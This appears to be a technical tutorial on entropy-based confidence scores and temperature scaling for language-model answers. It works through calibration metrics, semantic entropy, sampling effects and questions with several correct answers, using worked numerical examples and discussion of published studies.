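# Entropy-based confidence scores for language-model answers, and temperature scaling across knowledge domains

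## What the score measures and what calibration means

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. When it answers a question, it may put almost all the probability on one answer or spread it over several. An entropy-based confidence score summarizes that spread as a single number, which is high when one answer has most of the probability and low when several share it. People use these scores to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a human for checking. Some researchers also interpret them as a sign of how firmly the model holds an answer, but that interpretation needs its own argument.

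A model that gives its answers a raw score of 0.9 might be right nine times in ten in history but only seven times in ten in medicine. Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct this. It involves collecting questions with known answers, comparing the model's probabilities with how often it was right, and choosing one positive number, the temperature, that makes the two match more closely.

### From logits to entropy

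Take the question "Which organ produces insulin?", with the options pancreas, liver, kidney and spleen. The model first produces a logit for each option, a raw number that can be negative and has no fixed scale. Suppose the four logits are 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all four:

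$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}}$$

The probabilities are 0.767 for pancreas, 0.171 for liver, 0.038 for kidney and 0.023 for spleen. They depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 10 to all four logits would not change them.

The top probability is simply the largest of these, 0.767. Entropy takes in the whole list:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The four terms, 0.203, 0.302, 0.125 and 0.087, add up to 0.717 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). With four options, the entropy ranges from 0, when one option has all the probability, to ln 4 (about 1.386), when each option has a quarter.

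Entropy and top probability usually move together, but they are different quantities. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two options, the entropy is 0.673. If it assigns 0.6 to one option and divides the remaining 0.4 equally among three others, the entropy is 1.112. The top probability is 0.6 in both cases, but the entropy differs because it also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed.

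A temperature enters before the softmax. Divide every logit by a positive number T, then carry on as before:

| Option | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 4.0 | 0.950 | 0.767 | 0.535 |
| Liver | 2.5 | 0.047 | 0.171 | 0.253 |
| Kidney | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.119 |
| Spleen | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.093 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 0.214 | 0.717 | 1.157 |

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. The order of the options never changes, so the model's answer and its accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives a short proof that, for a fixed list of options, the entropy never falls as T rises. It also shows that when a service returns probabilities but hides the logits, raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same distribution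 as dividing the logits by T.

### Calibration and discrimination

So far nothing has depended on whether pancreas is the right answer. Calibration is where the truth comes in. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it by example: out of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The formal version demands this at every level of confidence *p*:

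$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. One wrong answer with a score of 0.767 doesn't show that the scores are miscalibrated, since about a quarter of answers with that score should be wrong if the scores are calibrated.

Discrimination is a score's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. Neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other, as Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) stress in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. Suppose one of two answers is right and the other is wrong. If both have a confidence of 0.5, calibration is perfect because half of the answers given 0.5 are correct, but there is no discrimination because the scores are equal. If the wrong answer instead has a confidence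 of 0.9 and the right one 0.99, the ranking is perfect, but the average confidence is 0.945 when only half of the answers are correct.

Discrimination is enough for sending the least confident tenth of the answers to a human, because the absolute values of the scores don't affect which answers are selected. A fixed rule such as "accept above 0.9" also needs calibration if it is to be used across subjects.

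### Four measures on one table

Perfect calibration at every value of *p* is impossible to check with finitely many answers, so people group answers into bins of similar confidence. Here is an invented set of 100:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
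| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 39 | 0.78 | 0.16 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.13. The bottom bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, so their gaps would partly cancel if we only compared overall confidence (0.78) with overall accuracy (0.69), a difference of 0.09. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Lamb and colleagues preferred bins with equal numbers of answers, which avoids nearly empty bins. The choice matters because ECE is biased in small samples. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.69 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the score would then be useless for ranking answers.

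**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If every answer in the table has exactly its bin's mean confidence, the AUROC is 0.61. A value below 0.5 usually means that someone has used an uncertainty score as a confidence score without reversing its sign. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) defines AUROC as if the correct answer should have the higher uncertainty. This must be a slip, since the paper's results make sense only if the correct answer should have the lower uncertainty.

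**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. On the same simplification the table gives 0.224. Lamb and colleagues set out the standard decomposition into three parts, which for this table are:

- miscalibration, 0.018;
- the unavoidable variance of the outcomes, 0.214;
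- resolution, 0.008, which is subtracted and measures how far accuracy differs between the bins.

The constant score of 0.69 would get a Brier score of 0.214, better than the table's 0.224. Correcting each bin to its true accuracy would lower the table's Brier score to 0.206. The confidence scores therefore carry a little information about which answers are right, but their overconfidence more than cancels the benefit.

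**Log loss** is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer, averaged over the questions. In the insulin example, the model gave pancreas, the correct answer, a probability of 0.767, so the log loss is 0.265. If spleen had been correct, the loss would have been 3.765. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, with no upper limit. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means that their expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true ones. ECE lacks this property, which is one reason people fit a temperature by minimising log loss and keep ECE for reporting.

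### Two things called temperature

Papers often use "temperature" for two different values of T, both of which divide the logits. The calibration temperature is fitted to questions with known answers and adjusts how the probabilities of an existing answer are read. A user picks the sampling temperature by hand to make generated text more or less varied, so it affects which answers the model produces.

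Sampling temperature affects any confidence score computed from several sampled answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that at a temperature of zero the model produces the same answer every time, so the apparent confidence is always 1 and is useless as a measure. Kuhn and colleagues found that raising the temperature made the samples more varied but less accurate, and that their scores discriminated best at 0.5.

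The same temperature can also be used for both calibration and sampling. Lamb and colleagues fitted a temperature on labelled questions, sampled with it, and compared the results with those at 1.0 and 0.5, the fixed settings used in earlier work. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the AUROC of entropy over sampled meanings was 0.755 at 1.0, 0.833 at 0.5 and 0.849 at the fitted temperature. On SQuAD, where the model is given a passage containing the answer, the figures were 0.590, 0.653 and 0.707. The answer being judged was always the model's most likely text, which temperature doesn't change, so the differences come from the uncertainty estimate. They are large enough to make studies with different sampling temperatures hard to compare.

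Confusing the calibration temperature with the sampling temperature can produce miscalibrated scores. Suppose the right calibration temperature for a model's raw logits is 1.5, but the software divides the logits by a sampling temperature of 0.5 before reporting probabilities. Fitting a calibration temperature to those probabilities will give 3. Anyone who then applies 3 to the raw logits will divide them by twice the correct value, making the probabilities too flat.

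The pattern in the insulin table also does not carry over to longer text. Generation software applies the sampling temperature one token at a time, and Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example where lowering it *raises* the entropy of the whole output. The first token is nearly a coin flip. If it takes the slightly more likely value, the second token is also nearly a coin flip; otherwise, the second token is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the first token more likely to take the value that leaves the second uncertain. Working through the example gives an entropy of 1.058 nats at a temperature of one third and 1.077 at one tenth. The effect is small and the example is artificial, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much it matters in real models.

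### Where the method came from

Guo and colleagues brought temperature scaling into general use in 2017, after noticing that the large image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older networks but much more overconfident. One 110-layer network, tested on photographs in 100 categories, had an ECE of 16.5%, and a single fitted temperature cut it to 1.3%. The gains on text were smaller. ECE fell from 8.0% to 4.1% for sorting news articles into 20 categories, and did not improve on a second news collection, where it was already below 1%. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the technique for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. Language modellers learned about the use of temperature in sampling separately, partly through a 2015 blog post by Andrej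 Karpathy on recurrent networks.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) is an early test of temperature scaling on question answering. It treats the log-probability of each candidate answer as its logit. For a three-billion-parameter model already retrained to separate right candidates from wrong ones, temperature scaling cut the ECE on a hard multiple-choice set from 0.144 to 0.075 and left accuracy at 43%. (The paper's ECE counts every candidate answer, not just the top one, so it is not directly comparable with Guo and colleagues' figures.) One example shows the method's limit. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the language model T5 put practically all its probability on respiration. Retraining moved 0.83 of that probability to photosynthesis, the correct answer. Temperature scaling could not have made this correction, because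 it never changes which option ranks first.

Jiang and colleagues also found that a temperature fitted in one domain may not suit another. They got 1.35 when they fitted it on one group of datasets and 1.13 when they fitted it on the test datasets, so using 1.35 on the test datasets flattened the scores too much.

A model can phrase the same free-text answer in many ways, so entropy over the exact wording can overstate the model's uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues therefore sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups, which they called semantic entropy. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings.

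They judged the method by AUROC alone. They argued that measuring calibration would require the total probability of every possible phrasing of the correct answer, which nobody can compute for free text. Lamb and colleagues accept that there is no single right way to assign probabilities to meanings, but think calibration should be measured anyway. They tried seven ways of turning the groups into probabilities and checked each against the marked answers. On the two question sets where the model had to answer from memory, calibration was poor at the usual fixed temperatures. The earlier AUROC results were sound, but they could not have shown this poor calibration.

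### The procedure in order

1. **Get the entropy**, either from the probabilities of listed options or from groups of sampled answers. This produces one number in nats for each question.
2. **Convert it to an entropy score** between 0 and 1, with higher meaning more confident. The result need not equal the chance of being right.
3. **Fit the calibration temperature** on questions with known answers. This produces one positive number, which belongs to that model and that set of questions. Since it acts on the logits, the first two steps then have to be run again with it in place.
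4. **Check the fit** on questions that played no part in it. This produces a reliability table like the one above, with ECE, log loss, Brier score and AUROC.
5. **Repeat the check in each domain** where the score will be used. This settles whether one temperature will serve for all of them.
6. **Repeat it when the model's state changes**, whether through new weights or a different kind of prompt. This settles whether the old temperature can stay or needs a new fit.

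## Getting an entropy from a model's answer

The insulin question came with four options, so it was clear which probabilities to put into the entropy formula. With free text, there are several distributions to choose from. When a model writes "The pancreas produces insulin", it assigns a probability at every position to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Those token probabilities imply a probability for each complete answer, and therefore for each meaning. Entropy can be computed over tokens, complete answers or meanings, and the results can differ a lot for the same question.

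| Distribution over | Formula | Cost | What the model has to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed options | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | One pass, or one per option | Probabilities of the options |
| Next token, averaged along the answer | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t H_t$ | One answer | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position |
| Whole answers | $-\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \ln P(y_s)$ | Several sampled answers | Probability of each token it produced |
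| Whole answers, length-normalised | $-\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \frac{1}{L_s}\ln P(y_s)$ | Several sampled answers | Probability of each token it produced |
| Meanings | $-\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$ | Several sampled answers, plus comparisons between them | Text alone, if you count answers |

Here *L* is the number of tokens in an answer, $H_t$ is the entropy at position *t*, *S* is the number of sampled answers, and *c* is a meaning.

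### Listed options

The quickest method is to label the options A to D, end the prompt with "Answer:" and read off the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. They won't add up to 1, because the model could also continue with "The" or a line break. Suppose the letters get 0.60, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Dividing each by their total of 0.70 gives 0.857, 0.071, 0.043 and 0.029, with an entropy of 0.56 nats. But a model that gave the letters 0.0060, 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002 would get the same entropy, even though 99.3% of its probability was on other tokens, so the letters' total is worth recording next to the entropy. A small total means the prompt needs changing or the software has missed a variant, such as the letter with a space in front, which is often a separate token and should count towards the same option.

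The alternative is to score the text of each option, as Jiang and colleagues did when they used each candidate's log-probability as its logit. This takes one pass per option and favours shorter options. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token option gets 0.25 and a five-token option gets 0.031. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.89 and 0.11, a gap due entirely to length. Option text also loses probability to other phrasings of the same answer. Scoring option letters avoids both problems, but a model may be biased towards a particular letter or position, so it makes sense to repeat the question with the options reordered and average the results. A temperature fitted to letter probabilities may not suit option-text probabilities, and vice versa.

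Some services return only the few most likely tokens. That is enough for option letters if all of them appear in the list. If one is missing, its probability is between zero and the smallest probability on the list. The missing tokens affect entropy over the whole vocabulary more. Suppose a service returns probabilities of 0.70, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The five known terms contribute 0.84 nats. The remaining 0.08 contributes least if four tokens have 0.02 each, and most if it is spread evenly over all the other tokens. The true entropy could be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.96 nats.

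When a service doesn't provide any probabilities, one can ask the same question many times and count how often the model chooses each option. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten-option questions in medicine, economics and business, sampling 100 answers per question from six open models and 50 from GPT-5.4. It reports entropy in bits, which can be converted to nats by multiplying by 0.693. The paper treats an entropy of zero as absolute certainty, which is too strong. A model with a 1% chance of choosing another option will still give the same answer 100 times in a row 37% of the time, and 50 times in a row 61% of the time. Having fewer samples therefore made GPT-5.4 more likely to look certain.

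### Token by token

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at each position, averaged over the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes it as the simplest estimate, since it needs only one generated answer.

Averaging entropy over all tokens can hide uncertainty about the answer, because most tokens in a sentence have little to do with whether the answer is right. Suppose that "The pancreas produces insulin" takes five tokens, with an entropy of 1.2 where the model names the organ and 0.05 everywhere else. The average is 0.28. If the model had replied with only the organ, in a single token with the same entropy, the score would have been 1.2. Averaging can also overstate uncertainty about the answer, because entropy may be low where the model names the organ but high at the start of the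 sentence, where several phrasings are possible. For long answers, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses the highest token entropy within a span as a baseline, so low-entropy tokens don't reduce the score.

A related quantity is the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model produced. Unlike token entropy, it ignores how the rest of the probability is distributed. For the two distributions in the previous section with a top probability of 0.6, the negative log-probability of the top answer is 0.511 in both, while the entropies are 0.673 and 1.112. Computing this average requires much less access to the model than computing entropy, because the service only has to return one probability per token.

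### Whole answers

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, worked out how to measure entropy over complete outputs for translation and speech recognition. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities. Computing the exact entropy would require summing over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. They therefore estimate the entropy from samples, in two ways.

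One estimator averages the negative log-probabilities of the sampled answers. The other adds up the token entropies along each sampled answer and averages those sums. Before any correction for length, both approach the true entropy as the number of samples grows. The second is usually steadier with few samples because it uses the full distribution at every position. Ordinary token entropy follows a single answer, so it leaves out the positions the model would have reached if it had started differently.

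Negative log-probabilities are hard to compare between answers of different lengths. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a two-token answer has a negative log-probability of 0.45 and a ten-token answer 2.23. Malinin and Gales divide by the number of tokens, which gives 0.22 for both. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that expected uncertainty doesn't depend on length. The assumption can fail, for example when the right answer is a short name and a long reply is more likely to be wrong. In their experiments, the division had a large effect on CoQA, where the questions are about a passage and the answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

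A second problem is that length-normalised scores are not a probability distribution, as *MARS* (2024) notes. In the capital-of-France example, if "It's Paris" takes three tokens and the other two answers take one each, normalising raises its score from 0.4 to 0.74, and the three scores add up to 1.34. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 and combining the two Paris answers gives an entropy of 0.27, compared with 0.33 using the original probabilities.

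The version without length normalisation is usually called "predictive entropy", as in *LProp* (2026). *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "naive entropy" for the length-normalised version.

### Meanings

Computing semantic entropy, which the previous section introduced with the Paris example, takes four steps. An example question is "How many amino acids does the standard genetic code encode?"

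1. **Sample several answers.** Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at a sampling temperature of 1. At each position they allowed only the 50 most likely tokens, and cut that list further to the tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Such cut-offs are common, but they remove rare answers before anyone can count them, which tends to lower the entropy.
2. **Test pairs for mutual entailment.** One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to recognise entailment; Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5.
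3. **Group the answers.** Each new answer joins the first group whose representative it matches, or starts its own. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but comparing with one representative per group needs fewer tests. Suppose seven answers say 20, two say 22 and one says 64. Grouping them takes at most 23 pairs.
4. **Take the entropy over the groups.** The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

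Counting answers like this gives the "discrete" version, which works even if the service returns only text. Farquhar and colleagues' main version adds up the length-normalised probabilities in each group and rescales the totals to 1. If those probabilities are 0.9 for each answer in the first group, 0.6 in the second and 0.5 in the third, the totals are 6.3, 1.2 and 0.5, and the entropy falls to 0.65. Likely answers already appear more often in the sample, so this version counts their likelihood twice if repeated answers stay in the sum. Lamb and colleagues include both versions among their seven.

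The 2023 paper gives another formula, the average of −ln *P*(*c*) over the groups. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it gives 1.42, which is more than ln 3 (1.10), the highest entropy three groups can have. Kuhn and colleagues call this estimator unbiased, but it can't be, because it weights every group equally. Averaging over the ten samples instead of the groups gives 0.80 again. Anyone comparing semantic entropies from two studies should check which formula each one used.

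Semantic entropy describes the question, not any particular answer to it. Farquhar and colleagues judged correctness on a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1. If that answer had been 64, the entropy would still have been 0.80. A score for the answer itself has to account for its group's share, which is done in the conversion step.

### How much ten samples can show

Ten answers form at most ten groups, each with a share of 0.1, so the discrete entropy can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A model with twenty equally likely meanings has a true entropy of 3.00 nats, which a score from ten answers can't reach. Ten answers also allow only 42 combinations of group sizes, so the scores take at most 42 values and many questions tie, especially at zero.

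Even well below the ceiling, the estimate is too low on average. If a model gives two meanings equal probability, the true entropy is 0.693. Two samples agree half the time, giving an entropy of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.693, so the average estimate is 0.347. With ten samples, the average rises to 0.640. The estimate is low partly because samples miss meanings. A meaning with a 5% chance fails to appear in ten samples 60% of the time. It is also low because chance makes the observed shares more unequal than the true ones, which lowers the entropy. The shortfall tends to grow with the number of possible meanings, so it is worst where the model is most uncertain.

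*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms the underestimate in experiments and proposes a correction that first estimates how many meanings the model could produce, including those that haven't appeared yet. The corrected entropy found wrong answers better than other estimators of semantic entropy, including the one using token probabilities. Surprisingly, the estimated number of meanings alone also beat many more complicated measures. Kuhn and colleagues had found a plain count of the observed groups useful but weaker than entropy, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.66 against 0.77 on CoQA.

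Taking more samples is the obvious remedy, but the model must generate a full answer for each one. A semantic entropy probe, which is a predictor trained to estimate the semantic entropy directly, needs less computation. *LProp* includes one among its baselines. The probe will reproduce any error in the entropies used to train it.

### When the model reasons first

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the average token entropy of the whole output reflects almost only the reasoning. For example, if 2,000 reasoning tokens average 0.3 nats and a three-token answer averages 1.0, the overall average is 0.301 nats. If the answer's entropy dropped to zero, the overall average would be 0.300.

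Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, computed this kind of average for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They sampled at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 but computed entropy from the logits before temperature scaling. The average still rose with the sampling temperature, because unlikely tokens led the model into positions where it was less certain. On an easy problem, correct attempts had visibly lower entropy than incorrect ones. On a hard problem that the model solved in 2 of 1,024 attempts, the correct attempts were not reliably lower. Two attempts are very few to judge by, but they show that discarding high-entropy reasoning can discard the right answer.

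Measuring only the final answer has a different problem. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 12", the model will then give 12 as its answer with a probability near 1, whatever doubts it had on the way. The entropy is close to zero because the reasoning has already settled the matter. Suppose ten separate attempts end in 12 seven times, 14 twice and 15 once, each with near-certainty at the last step. The entropy over final answers is 0.80 again, although it was almost nothing within each attempt. The general relation is

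$$H(A) = H(A \mid R) + I(A;R)$$

where *A* is the answer and *R* the reasoning. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty left once the reasoning is complete, and the second is the uncertainty that the reasoning resolves. To measure how uncertain the model is about the question, one has to sample the reasoning afresh each time and compare only the final answers. That makes ten samples expensive.

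### Which measure finds more errors

In Kuhn and colleagues' original tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, which answered 50.6% and 82.3% of the questions correctly, respectively. It beat sequence entropy, with or without length normalisation, on both sets at the larger model sizes. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on five question sets and six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, 0.691 for length-normalised sequence entropy, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full one.

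They also applied the discrete version to 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. Whole biographies are hard to compare, since one might begin with family and another with work. So they broke each text into claims, generated questions that each claim could answer, sampled three new answers per question and grouped these with the original claim. The discrete version again had a higher AUROC than asking the model, although asking the model gave slightly better accuracy when the worst 20% of claims were excluded. The entropy of four answers can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so the values aren't comparable with those from ten samples.

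These models are now old, and later comparisons are less one-sided. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) approximates entropy using only the top probabilities from sampled generations, without comparing their meanings, and reports better results than existing baselines on free-form questions. A July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describes the research on language models as "still largely heuristic", which seems fair given how often the ranking of methods changes with the set-up.

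*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) strongly favors measuring entropy over meanings rather than tokens. On multiple-choice questions, small models gave very short answers with a probability above 0.999 for each token, whether the answer was right or wrong, so token entropy couldn't separate the two. In one example, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model answered D with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats). These two results can't describe the same distribution. If D had a probability above 0.999, the chance of getting three other letters in five samples would be about one in a hundred million. The token probabilities and the samples must have come from different prompts or different temperatures, or an earlier token determined the answer. Software that reports probabilities after applying a very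 low sampling temperature would produce this pattern. The example is therefore weak evidence against token entropy, which may simply have been measured at the wrong temperature.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and they exclude consistent errors from its scope. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and found that some wrong answers varied across samples while others were stable. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) records the average token log-probability alongside semantic entropy because a model may repeat a wrong answer while giving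 its tokens low probability.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the logits directly, which keeps their overall level, information the softmax discards. It uses this level to distinguish cases that have the same semantic entropy. The usual training loss doesn't constrain the level, so whether it carries useful information has to be tested in each model.

### Answers in the wrong group

Grouping answers by meaning replaces one source of error with another, because the entailment test is sometimes wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand and found the test was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. A few mistakes can change the entropy considerably.

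Suppose four of the seven correct answers in the amino-acid example say "20" and three say "twenty". A program that compares strings will put them in separate groups, giving shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28, even though "20" and "twenty" mean the same thing. Converting numbers, units and spellings to a standard form before grouping prevents most errors of this kind. Merging answers that differ in meaning makes the entropy too low. If the program groups 20 with 22, for example, the entropy falls to 0.33.

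Dates are harder because the answers differ in content. LLaMA 2 Chat sometimes gave 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998 as the date BSkyB's digital service began. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so Farquhar and colleagues' program separated the two answers and flagged a confabulation, although both were correct. The same problem arises whenever one answer adds a detail, and longer answers have more room for details. A looser test would have helped here, but it would be dangerous for their medical example, in which a model sometimes names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes as KRAS G12D, which is wrong by one letter. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* argues that the test should be whether two answers state the same facts, and how precise those facts have to be depends on the question.

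The grouping rule matters too, because an imperfect test of mutual entailment may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If each new answer is compared with only one representative per group, the groups can then depend on the order of the answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* links every matching pair and treats each connected set as a group. This removes the dependence on order, but a single false match can join two large groups.

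Refusals need separate treatment because ten replies of "I don't know" form one group with an entropy of zero, just as ten identical answers do. Li and colleagues identify refusals by their similarity to a list of standard phrases and count them separately from right and wrong answers.

### Several correct answers

Even with perfect grouping, entropy is misleading when a question has more than one right answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare two questions. A model answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples when asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol. When asked for any over-the-counter drug that would help a headache, it answers acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. The model is right 90% of the time on both questions, but if the two wrong answers to each question agree with each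 other, the entropy is 0.33 for the first and 0.90 for the second.

To measure the effect, they built a set of 12,000 questions in six domains, including awards, rivers and mathematics, with one, two, four or six correct answers each. The questions come from the same templates and differ in details such as the range of years, which keeps their difficulty similar apart from the number of answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, with each entropy converted to a confidence out of 100:

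| | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from sequence entropy | 71.6 | 70.0 | 66.6 | 65.6 |
| Confidence from length-normalised sequence entropy | 91.5 | 90.9 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |

As the number of answers to a question increases, accuracy rises but every confidence score falls, and the semantic-entropy score falls most. That score is 12.8 points too high for questions with one answer and 16.5 points too low for questions with six. A single temperature can't correct both errors, because it would have to lower confidence on the one-answer questions and raise it on the six-answer ones. The length-normalised score hardly changes, but it is far too high throughout.

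The effect is stronger in larger models. As the number of correct answers to a question rose from one to six, another measure, the share of samples that agree, fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model has learned more of the correct answers and so alternates between more of them. If so, a model that has learned more can get a lower confidence score.

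A single model's entropy mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Malinin and Gales separate them by training several models on the same task and subtracting the average entropy of the individual models from the entropy of their averaged prediction. The difference measures how much the models disagree. If two models both split evenly between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, they don't disagree, and the whole 0.693 nats comes from the question. If one always says acetaminophen and the other always says ibuprofen, the average is the same even split, but all 0.693 nats come from disagreement. This method is rarely an option for large models because few people can afford to train several.

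Wang and colleagues propose adding up the sequence probabilities of the sampled answers, so that two likely answers both raise the confidence score instead of counting against each other. They report that this gave the best calibration of the methods they tried on mixed questions, and good results on questions with one answer. However, the sum doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a model that splits its probability between one right answer and one wrong one can also get a high total. Rewriting the question so that only one answer is correct is safer, where possible.

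## Turning the entropy into a score between 0 and 1

Several methods convert an entropy into a score between 0 and 1, and they can give very different results. The table shows the scores they give for the ten answers to the amino-acid question, which fell into groups with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and had an entropy of 0.80 nats.

| Conversion | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised by the number of samples | $1 - H/\ln 10$ | 0.65 |
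| Normalised by the number of groups | $1 - H/\ln 3$ | 0.27 |
| Exponential | $e^{-H}$ | 0.45 |
| Distance from the uniform distribution | $\ln 10 - H$ | 1.50 nats |
| Rescaled to the observed range | $(H_{max} - H)/(H_{max} - H_{min})$ | 0.50 if other questions ranged from 0 to 1.61 |
| Map learned from marked answers | fitted | depends on the data |
| Top share, for comparison | $\max_c P(c)$ | 0.70 |

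**The normalised score**, 1 − H/ln *k*, is 1 when one answer has all the probability and 0 when *k* answers share it equally. With listed options, *k* is the number of options. With sampled answers, someone has to choose *k*. Using the number of samples makes the score depend on the sample size. For example, 100 answers with the same three shares would score 0.83 instead of 0.65. Using the number of groups is worse, because the denominator then changes from question to question. Ten answers that split five to five score 0, while ten that split 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 score 0.09 despite having more than twice the entropy. If all ten agree, there is only one group and the formula divides zero by zero. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of samples is safer, provided that number stays fixed.

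For token entropy, *k* would be the size of the vocabulary, which would give almost every token a high confidence score. With 100,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 11.5 nats, so the uncertain organ token in the previous section, with an entropy of 1.2 nats, would score 0.90.

**The exponential score** is 1 divided by $e^{H}$, the effective number of answers, so it does not require *k* and never reaches 0. The effective number is 4 when four answers are equally likely, and 2.2 for the amino-acid question. Wang and colleagues used this conversion for all three entropies in their study of questions with several correct answers.

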